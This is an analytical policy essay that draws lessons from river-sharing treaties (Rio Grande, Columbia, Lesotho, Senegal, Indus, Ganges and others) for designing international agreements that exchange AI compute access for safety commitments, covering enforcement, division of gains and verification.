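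The treaty also delays any consequence for delivering too little water. Because the minimum is a five-year average, Mexico can deliver little for four years without breaching it. After an "extraordinary drought", which the treaty does not define, it can repay the shortfall over the next five years. If the American shares of two major reservoirs, including the one furthest upstream, fill up in the meantime, the treaty cancels the debt. A government short of water therefore has reason to wait for a tropical storm to fill them. In the model, a recipient that could cheat for five years without punishment would need a weight of 0.83 to keep its side of the bargain, and one that could cheat for ten would need 0.91.

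The United States was also slow to use its upstream position on the Colorado. In March 2025 it refused a Mexican request for water for Tijuana, citing Mexico's shortfalls in its own deliveries. This was the first refusal in the treaty's history. These special deliveries had averaged 1,678 acre-feet a year, about a thousandth of Mexico's entitlement. The United States resumed them in May, about a week after announcing a deal on the Rio Grande, according to KUSI's *Water deliveries to Mexico resume* (2025). It did not withhold the main Colorado deliveries, perhaps because doing so would have hurt farmers in Mexicali, while the water Texas wanted was behind dams in Chihuahua.

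### The tariff threat and the deal that followed

In December 2025 President Trump threatened an additional 5% tariff on Mexican imports and set a deadline of 31 December for water deliveries. Within days Mexico agreed to release 202,000 acre-feet (Zerpa (2025), *U.S., Mexico strike deal to settle Rio Grande water dispute*). In a fuller deal on 3 February 2026, Mexico promised at least 350,000 acre-feet a year in the new cycle and a detailed plan to repay its water debt, and the two governments agreed to meet monthly (USDA (2026), *Securing Critical Water Resources for South Texas Agriculture*).

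Mexico met the minimum for the first year, which ended on 24 October 2026, despite what its foreign ministry called extreme drought. The American agriculture secretary confirmed the delivery but pressed Mexico to repay its old water debt (Sánchez Jiménez, 2026, *Mexico Meets Minimum Annual Water Delivery to the US Despite Extreme Drought*). By 24 October, the International Boundary and Water Commission (IBWC) had credited only 3,159 acre-feet towards that debt, less than half of one percent. To clear the debt and meet the yearly minimum, Mexico would have to send about 565,000 acre-feet in each of the next four years, more than three times its yearly average in the last cycle.

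In the model, a tariff deters the recipient from breaching by making its outside option worse. Suppose the recipient has a rival offer worth 5, and a tariff after a breach would cost it 3 a year. Its outside option falls to 2, and the weight it must put on future payoffs to keep complying falls from 0.8 to 0.5. A supplier state with a large import market can therefore enforce a compute agreement even when its chips alone give it little leverage. But the recipient has to worry that the supplier will use the same tariff to demand things the agreement doesn't cover.

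The tariff may not fully explain the deliveries. The February deal replaced a five-year average with a yearly minimum, so a shortfall shows within twelve months, which would encourage compliance even without the tariff. One year of deliveries is not enough to separate the two effects.

The governments also describe the new promise differently. Rollins and Lindberg, two officials at the American agriculture department, wrote that the minimum applies "regardless of moisture conditions". Mexico's foreign ministry ties compliance to the water available in the basin. If the drought gets worse, the two sides could disagree about whether Mexico has broken the deal. A promise to test AI models "adequately" could cause the same kind of dispute in a compute agreement. The model above would not help there, because it assumes that everyone recognises a breach.

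### Summer water for winter fuel

Upstream and downstream states on the Syr Darya need its water in different seasons. Kyrgyzstan, upstream, runs the Toktogul reservoir and wants to release water in winter, when people need hydropower for heating. Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan want it in summer, mainly to grow cotton. After the Soviet Union broke up, the three states agreed that Kyrgyzstan would save its water for the summer and that its neighbours would send it fuel for the winter.

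The 1998 agreement required Kyrgyzstan and its downstream neighbours to agree each year on water releases, electricity transfers and compensation, according to the summary in Ecolex (1998), a database of environmental law. It also provided for guarantees such as lines of credit and security deposits. But fuel often arrived late or in smaller amounts than promised, and the compensation broke down in 2000–2001. Without fuel, Kyrgyzstan had to release water from its reservoir in winter to generate electricity, which left less for cotton the next summer.

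Abbink, Moller and O'Hara (2005), in *The Syr Darya River Conflict*, judge that the exchange generally failed, notably because the parties did not trust each other. Bernauer and Siegfried (2008), in *Compliance and Performance in International Water Agreements*, found that compliance with the 1998 agreement was "quite high", but argue that researchers should look beyond compliance and measure what an agreement achieves. Both findings can be true if governments kept modest yearly promises that fell well short of what the basin needed.

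The order of the exchange made it fragile. By the time the downstream states owed fuel, they had already harvested their cotton, and their only reason to deliver the fuel was the hope of water the next summer. Kyrgyzstan could not take back the water. The usual remedy is to split the exchange into small instalments, so that neither side has ever delivered much more than it has received. If the states in the model exchanged a twelfth of the yearly amounts each month, the recipient would need to give next month at least 0.4 times the weight it gives this month, which almost any government does. The seasons ruled this out on the Syr Darya, but they do not affect computing power. A supplier could release chip-hours monthly in return for monthly evidence that the recipient was keeping its commitments, provided that a breach would be detected that quickly.

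Uzbekistan tried to get out of the exchange by becoming self-sufficient in irrigation water. Kyrgyzstan, upstream, remains exposed to the weather. The region had one of its driest years in decades in 2025, and Kyrgyzstan restricted electricity use as the Toktogul reservoir neared a record low for the season, according to Water Politics' *Drought May Test Central Asia's New Cooperative Approach*. States in the basin have kept making short agreements. Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Tajikistan, for example, agreed on how to run a Tajik reservoir for a single summer, The Times of Central Asia reported.

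### Egypt and Ethiopia on the Nile

An upstream position does not always give a state power. Zeitoun and Warner (2006) argued in *Hydro-hegemony* that control of a shared river depends on a state's position on the river, its military, economic and political power, and its capacity to build infrastructure that uses the water. They considered Egypt the dominant state in the Nile basin, although it is furthest downstream.

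The 1959 agreement gave Egypt 55.5 billion cubic metres of the Nile's average annual flow and Sudan 18.5 billion. It gave nothing to Ethiopia, where about 85% of the water that reaches Egypt originates. For decades Ethiopia could not afford a large dam on its own, and international lenders were reluctant to finance one that Egypt opposed.

In 2011 Ethiopia began building the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam, largely with public money and bonds sold to its own citizens. It inaugurated the dam in September 2025 without a binding agreement with Egypt on how to operate it.

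The old arrangement fits the model badly because Ethiopia received nothing from it. With *v* at zero, no weight on the future is high enough to make compliance worthwhile. Ethiopia left the water alone because it lacked the money to use it, and began using it once it found the money. Export controls that deny a state frontier chips have the same weakness as a source of safety commitments. They may slow its AI developers, but a state without access has no access to lose, so it has no reason within the bargain to make promises or keep them.

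### A canal in the laboratory

Experiments can isolate the effect of being upstream or downstream from history and diplomacy. *Head-Enders as Stationary Bandits in Asymmetric Commons* (Janssen, Anderies and Cardenas, 2011) compares irrigation games played in a laboratory at Arizona State University and in villages in Thailand and Colombia. Each group of players shared an imaginary canal. Each player first decided how much to contribute to its upkeep, and the total determined how much water it carried. The players then took water in order, starting upstream, and the last one got whatever remained.

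Upstream players took more than an equal share, but when their share was very large, downstream players rebelled by contributing less to the canal. Groups did well only if the upstream players restrained themselves. The title refers to the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "stationary bandit", a robber who stays in one place and so has a reason to leave his victims enough to keep producing.

The downstream players had influence because the upstream players needed their contributions. The downstream players also had no other canal to join, so the games provide little evidence about recipients with several possible suppliers. The stakes were small, and the players were individuals who did not answer to voters or farmers.

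Abbink and colleagues built a game closer to a real river, with players in the positions of the three Syr Darya states and payoffs based on data from the region. Players could make agreements, but nothing enforced them. In the version published in 2010, *Sources of mistrust*, players struggled to cooperate even though cooperation would have produced the largest total gain. This suggests that the prospect of a larger total gain is not enough to secure cooperation when one side has to deliver first.

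### What recipients can withhold

In the canal game, the downstream players' contributions gave the upstream players a reason to take less water. States that want compute can offer energy, capital, minerals or access to their markets, but some of these would give them more leverage than others.

Energy is probably worth less than it looks, given Lokshin's finding on production costs. A supplier with other good sites has an outside option of its own. If it could get 4 a year elsewhere instead of 8 from the recipient, the weight it needs to keep supplying rises from 0.375 to 0.75.

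A recipient state's capital gives it leverage until the money is spent. The Saudi deals of May 2025 included more than $80 billion in cross-border AI investment, according to Egan. But once Gulf money has paid for a data centre in Texas, the supplier state has jurisdiction over the data centre. The recipient therefore has more leverage if it invests in instalments than if it makes a single large purchase.

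China's control over minerals has already led the United States to relax an export control. In October 2025 China announced broad new licensing rules for rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. After Presidents Trump and Xi met later that month, China suspended the rules for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Few other states could apply this kind of pressure, because China dominates the refining of these metals.

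Control over access to a market gives a state lasting leverage, since the supplying state's companies want to sell there every year. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal paper published by the Institute for Law & AI, suggests that middle powers could open their markets only to AI agents that meet certain standards. A large market such as the European Union could similarly make its purchases depend on a stable supply of compute. Smaller states would have to act together to do the same.

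What the supplier values also affects whether it would punish a breach of the safety terms. Suppose the supplier gains 8 a year, 7 from investment and 1 from safety. If the recipient abandons its safety work but keeps investing, the supplier still gains 7 − 3 = 4 a year by continuing, so its threat to end the deal is hard to believe. The American government justified its July 2026 rule for the UAE mainly by investment and military cooperation, so it would have the same difficulty if it later added safety commitments and the UAE neglected them.

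### How good are the outside options?

A recipient's outside option depends on what it wants from the supplier. A state that only needs answers from a capable model has a fairly good alternative in open-weight models. The best of these are Chinese and trail the strongest closed models by some months. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and by 3 December it led the open-weight models on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, as Sebastian Raschka reported that month in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

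A state can download such a model without promising to test anything. For many hospitals or ministries, a model a few months old may be worth more than half as much as the newest one. With the numbers above, that would push the recipient's required weight above 0.8. A supplier that offers only access to finished models could then secure only promises that are easy to keep, such as reporting misuse.

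A state that wants to train its own frontier models has worse alternatives, because it needs large numbers of advanced chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year and that most or all of them would go to Chinese companies. The UAE alone planned to import 500,000 American chips a year under its May 2025 agreement. Chinese production may have grown in the eighteen months since Kessler's estimate, but Chinese developers still want those chips too. Egan thought China's spending could eventually create a viable rival supply chain, but gave no date.

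A state that no longer needs American models because it can download open-weight ones still needs chips to run them for millions of people, so a chip supplier keeps some leverage over it. That leverage is weaker than it would be for training, since older chips can run the models.

Under this model, chips and computing time are therefore better to trade for demanding safety commitments than finished AI models are. The supplier should probably also look at the gap between its offer and the next best one, because it can improve its chips every year and still lose leverage if its rivals improve theirs faster.

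### Hold-up

A recipient with a poor outside option is more likely to comply, but the supplier can also demand more of it. Suppose access is worth 10 a year to a recipient with a weight of 0.9, and a rival's offer is worth 5. The recipient will accept compliance costs of up to 0.9 × (10 − 5) = 4.5 a year before breaching becomes more attractive. If it builds a campus around American chips and the value of the rival's offer falls to 1, that limit rises to 0.9 × (10 − 1) = 8.1. The supplier could then double its demands from 4 to 8 and the recipient would still comply, although its yearly gain would fall from 6 to 2.

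The requirement that G42 become an American company by April 2027 came after the Emiratis had committed themselves to American chips, so the United States may have used that commitment to demand more. But G42 also got an exemption from licensing, and the published record does not show whether it sees the change as a concession it chose to make.

Hold-up can also run the other way. An American company that has built a data centre in the Gulf cannot move the building, so the host government could raise its taxes or its electricity price. If each side has invested on the other's territory, both have something to lose, as the United States and Mexico do on their two rivers. The Colorado case suggests that this protection works poorly when retaliation would hurt people other than those responsible.

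A party that fears unreliable supply invests less or pays for a substitute. The last sugar mill in the Rio Grande valley of Texas closed in 2024 after years of water shortage. The region has lost nearly 8,400 jobs to water scarcity, according to Texas Public Radio's *Both sides are running out of water* (2026). Mexico's missing deliveries explain only part of the loss, because drought on both sides of the border also contributed. Uzbekistan's search for its own water and the European Commission's plans for more European computing capacity are both ways to protect against unreliable supply from a neighbour or ally.

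Before it builds, a recipient can reduce the risk with a written agreement that fixes the quantity, price and conditions of supply until the investment has paid off. It can also ask for a deposit that it keeps if the supplier adds new demands. The Syr Darya agreement provided for guarantees, but fuel still arrived late, which shows that the party relying on a guarantee needs to hold it before the exchange starts.

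### Promises after power has shifted

So far the numbers have stayed the same each year, but AI could change them quickly. *Treaty-Following AI* considers states that accept limits on their own AI in return for a share of the benefits from a leading state. They may fear that the leader will break its promise once it is far enough ahead that they can no longer enforce it.

The rule shows why this fear is reasonable. The supplier in the example keeps its side because the recipient's commitments are worth 8 a year to it. If its lead grew until those commitments were worth 3, the same as the cost of supply, it would need a weight of 1 to keep supplying. It would stop, and a recipient that expected this would have less reason to comply in the meantime.

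The recipient need not know when the shift will come. Suppose it would give next year's gains a weight of 0.9 if the deal were secure, but sees a 50% chance each year that the supplier will abandon the deal whatever the recipient does. Its effective weight is then 0.45, just above the 0.4 it needs to comply when it has no rival offer. With a rival offer worth 5, it needs 0.8, so it would comply only if it put the yearly chance of being abandoned at 11% or less. The United States rewrote its terms for the Gulf several times in eighteen months, and in June 2026 it cut off foreign users who had broken no promise. Given that record, few recipients could be sure that the risk is that low.

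The paper proposes building the promise into the AI systems themselves. A state would deploy AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that follow its instructions but refuse to violate a designated treaty. If agents allocated computing power, for example, they would refuse an order to cut off a recipient in good standing. The paper argues that this could make promises to share future benefits "nearly irrevocable", but acknowledges that many technical and legal problems remain.

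The hardest of these problems for a compute agreement is that the supplier would own the agents. If it wanted to break its promise, it could retrain them, replace them or give the order to people instead. The recipient would need a way to confirm which agents were in charge and to learn of any change in time to respond. Even then, the agents would bind the supplier only as long as replacing them would harm it.

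A supplier could instead provide something lasting at the start, such as chips installed in the recipient's country. The recipient would then keep part of the benefit even if the supplier later lost interest in the deal. But the recipient would also have less to lose by leaving the deal, so it would be more tempted to drop its own commitments. A middle course is to deliver chips in batches, each large enough to be worth having if the deal collapses and small enough that the recipient still wants the next one.

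## How should the gains from access be divided?

In the last section's repeated bargain, the assumed gains were 6 a year for the recipient and 5 for the supplier. Real governments have to negotiate that split, and it affects whether the deal lasts, because a party with a small share of the gains loses little by leaving. A few river treaties contain formulas for dividing gains, and states have used them long enough to find their faults.

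### From sharing water to sharing benefits

When two states divide a river's water, more for one usually means less for the other. In *Beyond the River* (2002), Claudia Sadoff and David Grey of the World Bank argued that states should focus on the benefits the water produces. Power, crops and flood protection can all increase if states put each dam where it works best, for example in cool highlands instead of a desert where much of the reservoir would evaporate. States can then share the larger benefits by transferring money or electricity. Sadoff and Grey also counted a healthier river, less harm from suspicion between neighbours, and the wider trade that better relations allow as benefits.

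The dispute over the Columbia River had followed a similar course decades earlier. After a flood in 1948, the United States proposed a dam in Montana whose reservoir would have extended 42 miles into Canada, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Columbia River Treaty Review* (2022). Canada objected and proposed to divert up to 15.5 million acre-feet of the river (about 19 billion cubic metres) for its own use. The two countries' boundary-waters commission recommended a compromise in which Canada would store water upstream, which would benefit both countries.

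Few states have followed this example. McCracken and colleagues found benefit sharing in only three of 284 agreements. One reason may be that benefits are hard to measure. A gauge at the border can measure how much water crosses it, but the electricity a country would have made without its neighbour's dam has to be estimated.

### The Columbia: half of the extra power

Canada built three dams under the 1961 treaty. They hold back the spring snowmelt and release it later, so that American dams downstream can run more of it through their turbines. Canada receives half of the extra power. The treaty text, reprinted in CSG West's *Columbia River Treaty Protocol and Documents* (2023), has officials from both countries calculate that amount about five years in advance:

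1. They forecast electricity demand in the American Northwest and list the power stations that will meet it.
2. They calculate what the thermal stations on that list and a fixed set of American dams could produce with the Canadian storage.
3. They repeat the calculation without the Canadian storage.
4. They subtract the second result from the first and credit Canada with half of the difference.

Under the Columbia River Treaty, Canada receives half of the extra power that its water storage lets American dams generate. If the American system could supply 1,000 megawatts with the storage and 800 without it, the benefit is 200 and Canada gets 100. Officials use river flows from the thirty years after July 1928 to calculate the benefit separately for capacity, the power the dams can reliably supply in the driest stretch of that record, and for average energy over a year. In the year before August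 2024, Canada's half was 1,141 megawatts of capacity and an average of 454 megawatts of energy, according to a memo to a regional power council by Light, O'Toole and Shurts (2024), *Update on Columbia River Treaty Negotiations*.

Some details of the calculation favour Canada. Each additional reservoir on a river adds less power than the one before, so a reservoir is credited with more power if officials count it earlier. Under the treaty, they count the Canadian storage immediately after 13 million acre-feet of American storage and ahead of anything built later. They also assume that the American dams make the best possible use of the improved flow. Nobody adjusts the figures afterwards, so Canada's share stays the same even if an operator spills water past the turbines to help young salmon reach the sea.

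The United States paid separately for flood control, with payments of $1.2 million, $52.1 million and $11.1 million as the three dams came into service, a total of $64.4 million for sixty years of protection. *Columbia River Treaty* (2013) describes this as half the estimated present worth of the future flood benefits, which puts the full estimate at $128.8 million. Canada also sold its first thirty years of power to American utilities for $254 million, and the two sums largely paid for the dams.

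### Why the calculation became disputed

American utilities came to think they were paying for power the Canadian dams no longer gave them. Salmon and steelhead were added to the endangered species list from 1991 on, and operators changed how they ran the river to protect them. Light and colleagues call Canada's share a "calculated hypothetical", based on principles with little relevance to how the system runs today. WPUDA, which represents public utility districts in Washington State, cites analysis by the federal power agency Bonneville that the computed benefits are about ten times what actual operation would give. The utilities have an interest in that figure, because their customers would gain from a smaller Canadian share. American officials valued Canada's share at between $229 million and $335 million a year.

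British Columbia, which receives the power, argued that the formula leaves out much of what Americans gain. *How the U.S. Benefits From Treaty Coordination With Canada* (Government of British Columbia, 2013) lists reliable energy supply, lower flood risk and better flows for salmon. The province also points out that its share was always expected to shrink. As the Northwest adds other power stations, the Canadian dams contribute a smaller part of the total, and on some assumptions the formula would have given Canada nothing by the end of the 2020s. In 2024 Canada and the United States replaced the formula with a schedule of declining amounts to 2044. Bankes notes in *The Modernization of the Columbia River Treaty* (2025) that no rationale for the schedule was published.

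Fixing the sum in advance spared the two countries arguments over dry years and salmon runs, but it also let the calculations diverge from actual conditions on the river for decades. American officials eventually estimated that ending the treaty would raise U.S. net revenue by $180 million to $280 million a year, although it would also make the river's flow less predictable. A country that expects to do better without an agreement is an unreliable partner, even if it has always met its obligations.

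### Lesotho: a share of what the buyer saves

South Africa needed water for the industrial region around Johannesburg. It could pump water up from the Orange River inside its own territory or pay for dams and tunnels in Lesotho's mountains. The Lesotho option was cheaper, and the 1986 treaty, available in the FAOLEX legal database, gives Lesotho 56% of the saving and South Africa 44%.

Suppose the pumping scheme would cost 100 and the Lesotho project 60. The saving is 40, so Lesotho receives 0.56 × 40 = 22.4 and South Africa keeps 17.6. South Africa also pays all the costs of the water transfer, so it spends 60 + 22.4 = 82.4 instead of 100. It does not gain ownership of the works in return.

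The treaty's estimate of the saving was 1,297.25 million maloti for Lesotho and 1,019.27 million rand for South Africa. The two currencies have equal value, so the total was 2,316.52 million and Lesotho's share was exactly 56%. These are present values for January 1995 at 1985 prices, and the negotiators discounted later costs by 6% a year.

Lesotho receives this sum as a monthly royalty with a fixed part and a variable part:

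- The fixed part covers the saving on construction. South Africa pays it for fifty years from January 1995, adjusted for inflation.
- The variable part covers the savings on pumping electricity and on other running costs. South Africa pays it on each cubic metre delivered.

The treaty makes one deduction from the fixed part. Building the project also raised Lesotho's income from the customs union it shares with South Africa, and the treaty counts that extra income as an advance. The advance equals 10.69% of the cost of the Lesotho works, or about 6.4 in the example if those works account for the whole 60. That leaves 16 to pay as royalties, or about 1 a year when spread over fifty years at 6%. The manual for the full calculation fills three volumes, according to the Lesotho Highlands Water Project's *The Beginnings*.

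This formula has given Lesotho a steady income. In 2020/21 South Africa received 780 million cubic metres of water and paid R1,042 million in royalties, its water department told the Parliamentary Monitoring Group. The Lesotho newspaper Sunday Express has since reported receipts of about 4.2 billion maloti a year. The Institute for Justice and Reconciliation's *Time to Rethink Water Deal Says Lesotho* (2026) puts the royalties at about 10% of the government's budget. Under the treaty, only the fixed part of the payment ends in 2044 and South Africa keeps paying for each cubic metre, though the Institute says that the compensation framework expires that year.

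The formula's weak point is its figure for the cost of the alternative. South Africa never built the pumping scheme, so that figure is an engineers' estimate from the 1980s, adjusted for inflation and for changes in the project. If a real alternative became much cheaper or more expensive, the royalty would not change to reflect that.

A fair split between governments also does not guarantee that the money reaches the people who gave something up for it. The World Bank's *Project Performance Assessment Report* (2010) found that the project's second stage met its targets for water and royalties, but that the fund meant to spend royalties on Lesotho's poor failed. Bribery on the project later became better known than its royalty formula.

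### Senegal: owning the works in common

Under a 1978 convention, Mali, Mauritania and Senegal own the main works on the Senegal River in common, including the Manantali dam in Mali and the Diama dam near the river's mouth. No state can withdraw its part. Common ownership let them avoid calculating what one state owes another for using its dam. Their basin organisation divides the costs in proportion to the total benefit each state expects from power, irrigation and navigation, and it divides each benefit by a separate set of percentages.

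| | Mali | Mauritania | Senegal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the dams | 35.3% | 22.6% | 42.1% |
| Electricity | 52% | 15% | 33% |
| Irrigable land | 2.4% | 33.6% | 64% |
| Navigation | 80% | 12% | 8% |

Senegal pays 42.1% of the cost of the dams and gets a third of the power but nearly two thirds of the irrigable land. Mali pays 35.3% and gets about half of the power. It also gets most of the navigation benefit, because it is landlocked and a navigable river would give it a route to the sea.

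These percentages depend on forecasts too. Manantali was finished in 1988 but produced no electricity until 2001, and the navigation scheme stalled for decades, so Mali bore part of the cost for a benefit that hardly arrived. Joint ownership still has an advantage over the other two formulas. The three states share the power that the plant actually produces, so they do not have to agree on what would have happened without it. (Brazil and Paraguay also own Itaipu jointly, though they have quarrelled over its tariff.)

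### What theory gives the upstream state

In "Sharing a river" (2002), the economists Stefan Ambec and Yves Sprumont asked whether any division of the gains is fair to every state along a river. They turned the two old legal claims into limits. Harmon's doctrine gives the minimum, so no state or group of states should get less than it could secure by itself. The downstream claim to the river's natural flow gives the maximum, so none should get more than it could if no other state used the water.

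Exactly one division satisfies both limits. It gives each state the amount it adds to what the states upstream of it could make together. Suppose a river carries four units of water, all from the upstream state. Farmers there earn 1 from each unit, and farmers downstream would earn 2.5. The upstream state can make 4 alone, and the two states can make 10 together if the water flows down. The upstream state must get at least 4, and no more than 4, since that is all it could make if its neighbour did not exist. The downstream state therefore pays it 4 and keeps 6. If a third state further down raised the total to 18, it would keep the extra 8.

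In practice, upstream states ask for more than this and usually get it. Lesotho could have earned little from its surplus water without South Africa, so under the theory it would receive almost none of the saving of 40 in the example above, but under the treaty it received 22.4.

The main reason is that the downstream state cannot collect its 6 without the upstream state's consent. If both can refuse and are equally patient, they would probably split the gain of 6 equally and end with 7 and 3. An upstream state may also have a plan that would hurt its neighbour, as Canada did when it proposed the diversion. The upstream state gives up things not counted in farm income too, such as valleys lost to flooding and control over its river.

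Ambec and Sprumont's upper limit is more persuasive for rivers than for chips. No state made the rain that falls on its mountains, so there is a case against letting it charge the most its neighbour would pay. American and Taiwanese companies made their chips at great expense, and they have other buyers. If another customer would pay 8 for the chips in this example, the supplier will not sell them for 4, and the recipient can keep at most 2.

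### The three formulas in compute terms

| River formula | Compute equivalent | What the two states must estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Columbia | A reserved share of the extra capacity | What the supplier could have built without the recipient |
| Lesotho | A payment based on the recipient's next best supplier | What that supplier would really charge |
| Senegal | A jointly owned data centre | Each state's future use of it |

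**A reserved share of capacity.** The recipient takes Canada's role. It provides land, power and perhaps capital, the supplier's companies run the chips, and the recipient gets part of the additional computing power. Suppose American companies could bring 1,000 megawatts of data centres into service at home, or 1,400 if they also used sites in the Gulf. The gain is 400 megawatts, and the host's half is 200. But if the companies could have built another 300 elsewhere, the Gulf sites added only 100 and the host is due 50. Lokshin's finding that production costs differ little between countries suggests that it would be hard to agree on how much they could have built elsewhere.

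The two states could agree on a percentage at the start instead of estimating the "without" case. G42, for example, originally requested a fifth of the chips that the UAE planned to import. A percentage of all capacity is safer for the recipient than a fixed number of chips, since frontier models need more compute every year. A host could also adopt a useful rule from the Columbia River Treaty, that the agreed share should not shrink if the operator leaves chips idle.

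**A payment tied to the next best supplier.** Under the Lesotho formula, the supplier of compute would take Lesotho's place. If equivalent computing power would cost the recipient 100 from a rival and costs 60 to supply under the agreement, the recipient pays the 60 plus 56% of the 40 saved, or 22.4, in money or in safety commitments. The supplier therefore gains more when its cost is further below the rival's price.

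A compute agreement would need more frequent revision than a water treaty. Suppose the rival's price falls to 80 after a few years. A recipient still bound to pay 82.4 would do better to leave. Recalculating with the new price gives a saving of 20, of which the supplier gets 11.2, so the recipient pays 71.2 and has a reason to stay. The rival's offer would also be harder to verify. South Africa's alternative was a known site that engineers from both countries could examine, whereas a rival's offer of chips may be secret or come with political conditions, and the recipient has an incentive to exaggerate how good it is.

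The two states could jointly own a data centre and its chips, split the running costs, and each have a right to a stated share of the computing time. Their shares of the costs and the computing time need not match. For example, a recipient that supplies cheap power could pay 40% of the cost and take half of the chip-hours. MGX's stake in the Paris data centre project resembles this arrangement, although companies own the project, not states.

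Joint ownership weakens the supplier's threat to cut off access, because a cutoff would idle property it partly owns. This protects the other parties less than it does on the Senegal River, since a data centre needs new chips within several years, whereas a dam works for generations. The supplier state could refuse to license the new chips, so the agreement would have to cover replacements as well as the first set. It would also have to specify whose law applies inside the data centre.

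### What is a safety commitment worth?

Each formula counts safety measures as a contribution by the recipient, with a cost to the recipient and a value to the supplier. In the Lesotho example, the recipient owes 22.4 on top of the 60. Suppose it promises safety measures that cost it 6 and are worth 10 to the supplier. The two states could agree to credit the measures at 8, halfway between. The recipient then pays the supplier 14.4 and spends 6 on safety, a total of 20.4 instead of 22.4. The supplier gets 14.4 in money and safety measures worth 10, a total of 24.4, so each state is better off by 2.

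The cost of 6 is easy to estimate, because the recipient can add up what it spends on testers, guards and delays. The value of 10 is harder, because it is an estimate of harm that does not happen. If a serious incident would cost the supplier 1,000 and the measures cut the yearly chance of one from 2% to 1%, they are worth 10 a year. If they cut it only to 1.9%, they are worth 1, and the supplier should not buy them at a cost of 6. Nobody can tell which case is true by watching, since years without an incident are likely in both. Americans and Canadians fell out over a possible tenfold error even though they were dividing the gains from electricity, which engineers can meter.

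Among these treaties, the flood control payments on the Columbia come closest to pricing a safety commitment, because they too were for damage avoided. The negotiators had decades of flow records and knew which towns stood on low ground. Even so, British Columbia later argued that the storage had saved the United States billions of dollars, compared with an original estimate of $128.8 million. Inflation and growth along the river explain some of that gap. Negotiators would have no comparable record for catastrophic misuse of AI.

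AI safeguards also benefit more states than flood control does. Suppose a recipient's safeguards cost 6 and are worth 10 to the world but only 2 to the supplier. The supplier would not pay for them alone, so other states would have to contribute, as they agreed to do on the Rhine. French potash mines were making the river salty, and a 1976 convention divided the cost of reducing the salt among the Netherlands (34%), France and West Germany (30% each) and Switzerland (6%). The arrangement also shows a danger of paying for restraint, since France's neighbours were paying it to stop harming them. A recipient with a careless AI laboratory could likewise ask for more than one with a careful laboratory. Paying for compliance with a common standard, whatever the recipient did before, would reduce the incentive to be careless.

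The Lesotho treaty deals with some harms without putting a monetary value on them. It requires that communities affected by the project keep a standard of living no lower than before, and South Africa pays for the necessary measures. A supplier could similarly reimburse the audited cost of a recipient's testing and security, and make access conditional on that work. The two states would not have to agree on the probability of a disaster. But reimbursement does not give anyone an incentive to do the work well. The World Bank found that the dam was built ahead of schedule while the resettlement programme fell short.

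Leaving safety out of the formula altogether has a worse precedent. Light and colleagues note that the Columbia treaty recognised only two purposes, power and flood control. Water for salmon depended on supplementary agreements that the two sides had to make each year. A compute agreement that gave exact figures for chips and investment, but only general language for safety, would probably leave safety dependent on similar agreements.

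## How can each side check what the other is doing?

A supplier that credits a recipient for safety work needs evidence that the work was done, and a recipient entitled to a share of capacity needs to know how much capacity there is in total. River states get their figures from joint measurement, inspection visits and, more recently, satellites.

### The Indus: two commissioners and their data

*The Indus Waters Treaty* requires India and Pakistan to exchange daily figures for river flow, reservoir releases and canal withdrawals. Each side sends these figures monthly, no later than three months after the month they cover. Each government appoints a commissioner, usually a senior engineer, and the two form the Permanent Indus Commission. They must meet at least once a year and tour the rivers every five years, and either can demand a prompt visit to a particular dam or canal. A country planning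 works likely to materially affect the other must also send it the design data.

India and Pakistan used these powers often. *Brief Provisions of Indus Waters Treaty 1960*, a summary that India's Ministry of Water Resources wrote after 2013, reports 117 tours and 110 meetings, or about two of each a year. Chatham House (2026), a British think tank, credits the commission and the treaty's outside experts with helping to manage disputes such as the one over India's Baglihar dam.

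The commission had largely stopped working before India put the treaty in abeyance in April 2025. In The News' *Weaponising river flows* (2026), Pakistan's commissioner, Syed Mehr Ali Shah, says that it last met in May 2022 and that regular correspondence has been pending since August 2023. He wants India to resume data sharing and inspections.

India still sent one flood warning in August 2025, through its High Commission in Islamabad. Yousaf (2025) quotes the message, which named the river Tawi, gave a date and time, and described the situation as "high flood", but included no figure for the flow. Indian sources told Outlook India that India had shared the warning on humanitarian grounds, while Pakistan said the treaty required India to send it through the commission.

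Pakistan can still measure the water that crosses its border. Its commissioner detected abrupt changes on the Chenab between 7 and 15 December 2025, the foreign minister said, according to DW. But a gauge in Pakistan cannot show whether an Indian operator closed a gate or the weather changed, and the logbooks that could show this are in India. An arbitration court ordered India to produce operating data for two dams by 9 February 2026, and India missed the deadline, according to unnamed sources in Aaj News' *Indus Waters Treaty* (2026). A neutral expert hearing a related case has planned no further site visits, according to a letter published by the Permanent Court of Arbitration (2025). He asked Pakistan for its analysis of how India had used the storage at Baglihar, and invited India to comment.

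A supplier that relied only on a joint commission to monitor exported chips could lose its information in the same way if the recipient stopped attending.

### The Ganges: measuring on both sides of the border

India and Bangladesh measure the Ganges together. Under the 1996 *Treaty on Sharing of the Ganga/Ganges Waters at Farakka*, a joint committee stations teams at the Farakka barrage in India and at Hardinge Bridge in Bangladesh. The teams at Farakka record the daily flow below the barrage, in the canal that takes India's share, and at the navigation lock.

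Bangladesh needs all these figures because its share depends on the total. If 70,000 cusecs (cubic feet per second) or less reach Farakka, each country normally gets half. Suppose the teams measure 30,000 cusecs below the barrage and 36,000 in India's canal, with almost nothing at the lock. The total is 66,000, so Bangladesh should have received 33,000 and is 3,000 short. From its own gauge at Hardinge Bridge, Bangladesh could tell that the river was low but not who was responsible.

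The committee has met three times a year, with visits to both sites. On 22 November 2026 it held what officials called its last meeting under the treaty, according to the Bangladeshi news service bdnews24 (*গঙ্গা চুক্তির বাস্তবায়ন নিয়ে শেষ সভা করল ঢাকা-দিল্লি*, 2026). The treaty expires on 12 December, and the legal basis for the joint teams expires with it.

Even shared measurements have not ended arguments about compliance. Dialogue Earth's *Is India sharing the Ganga's water fairly?* describes an analysis of twenty years of data, which found that India released more water on average over the dry season than the treaty required. But Bangladesh is guaranteed 35,000 cusecs in three ten-day periods each spring, and India released less than that in 17 of the 30 such periods between 2008 and 2017. In eight of them the shortfall was between 12% and 38%. An annual total can hide this kind of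 breach, so a compute agreement that promises chip-hours should count them monthly.

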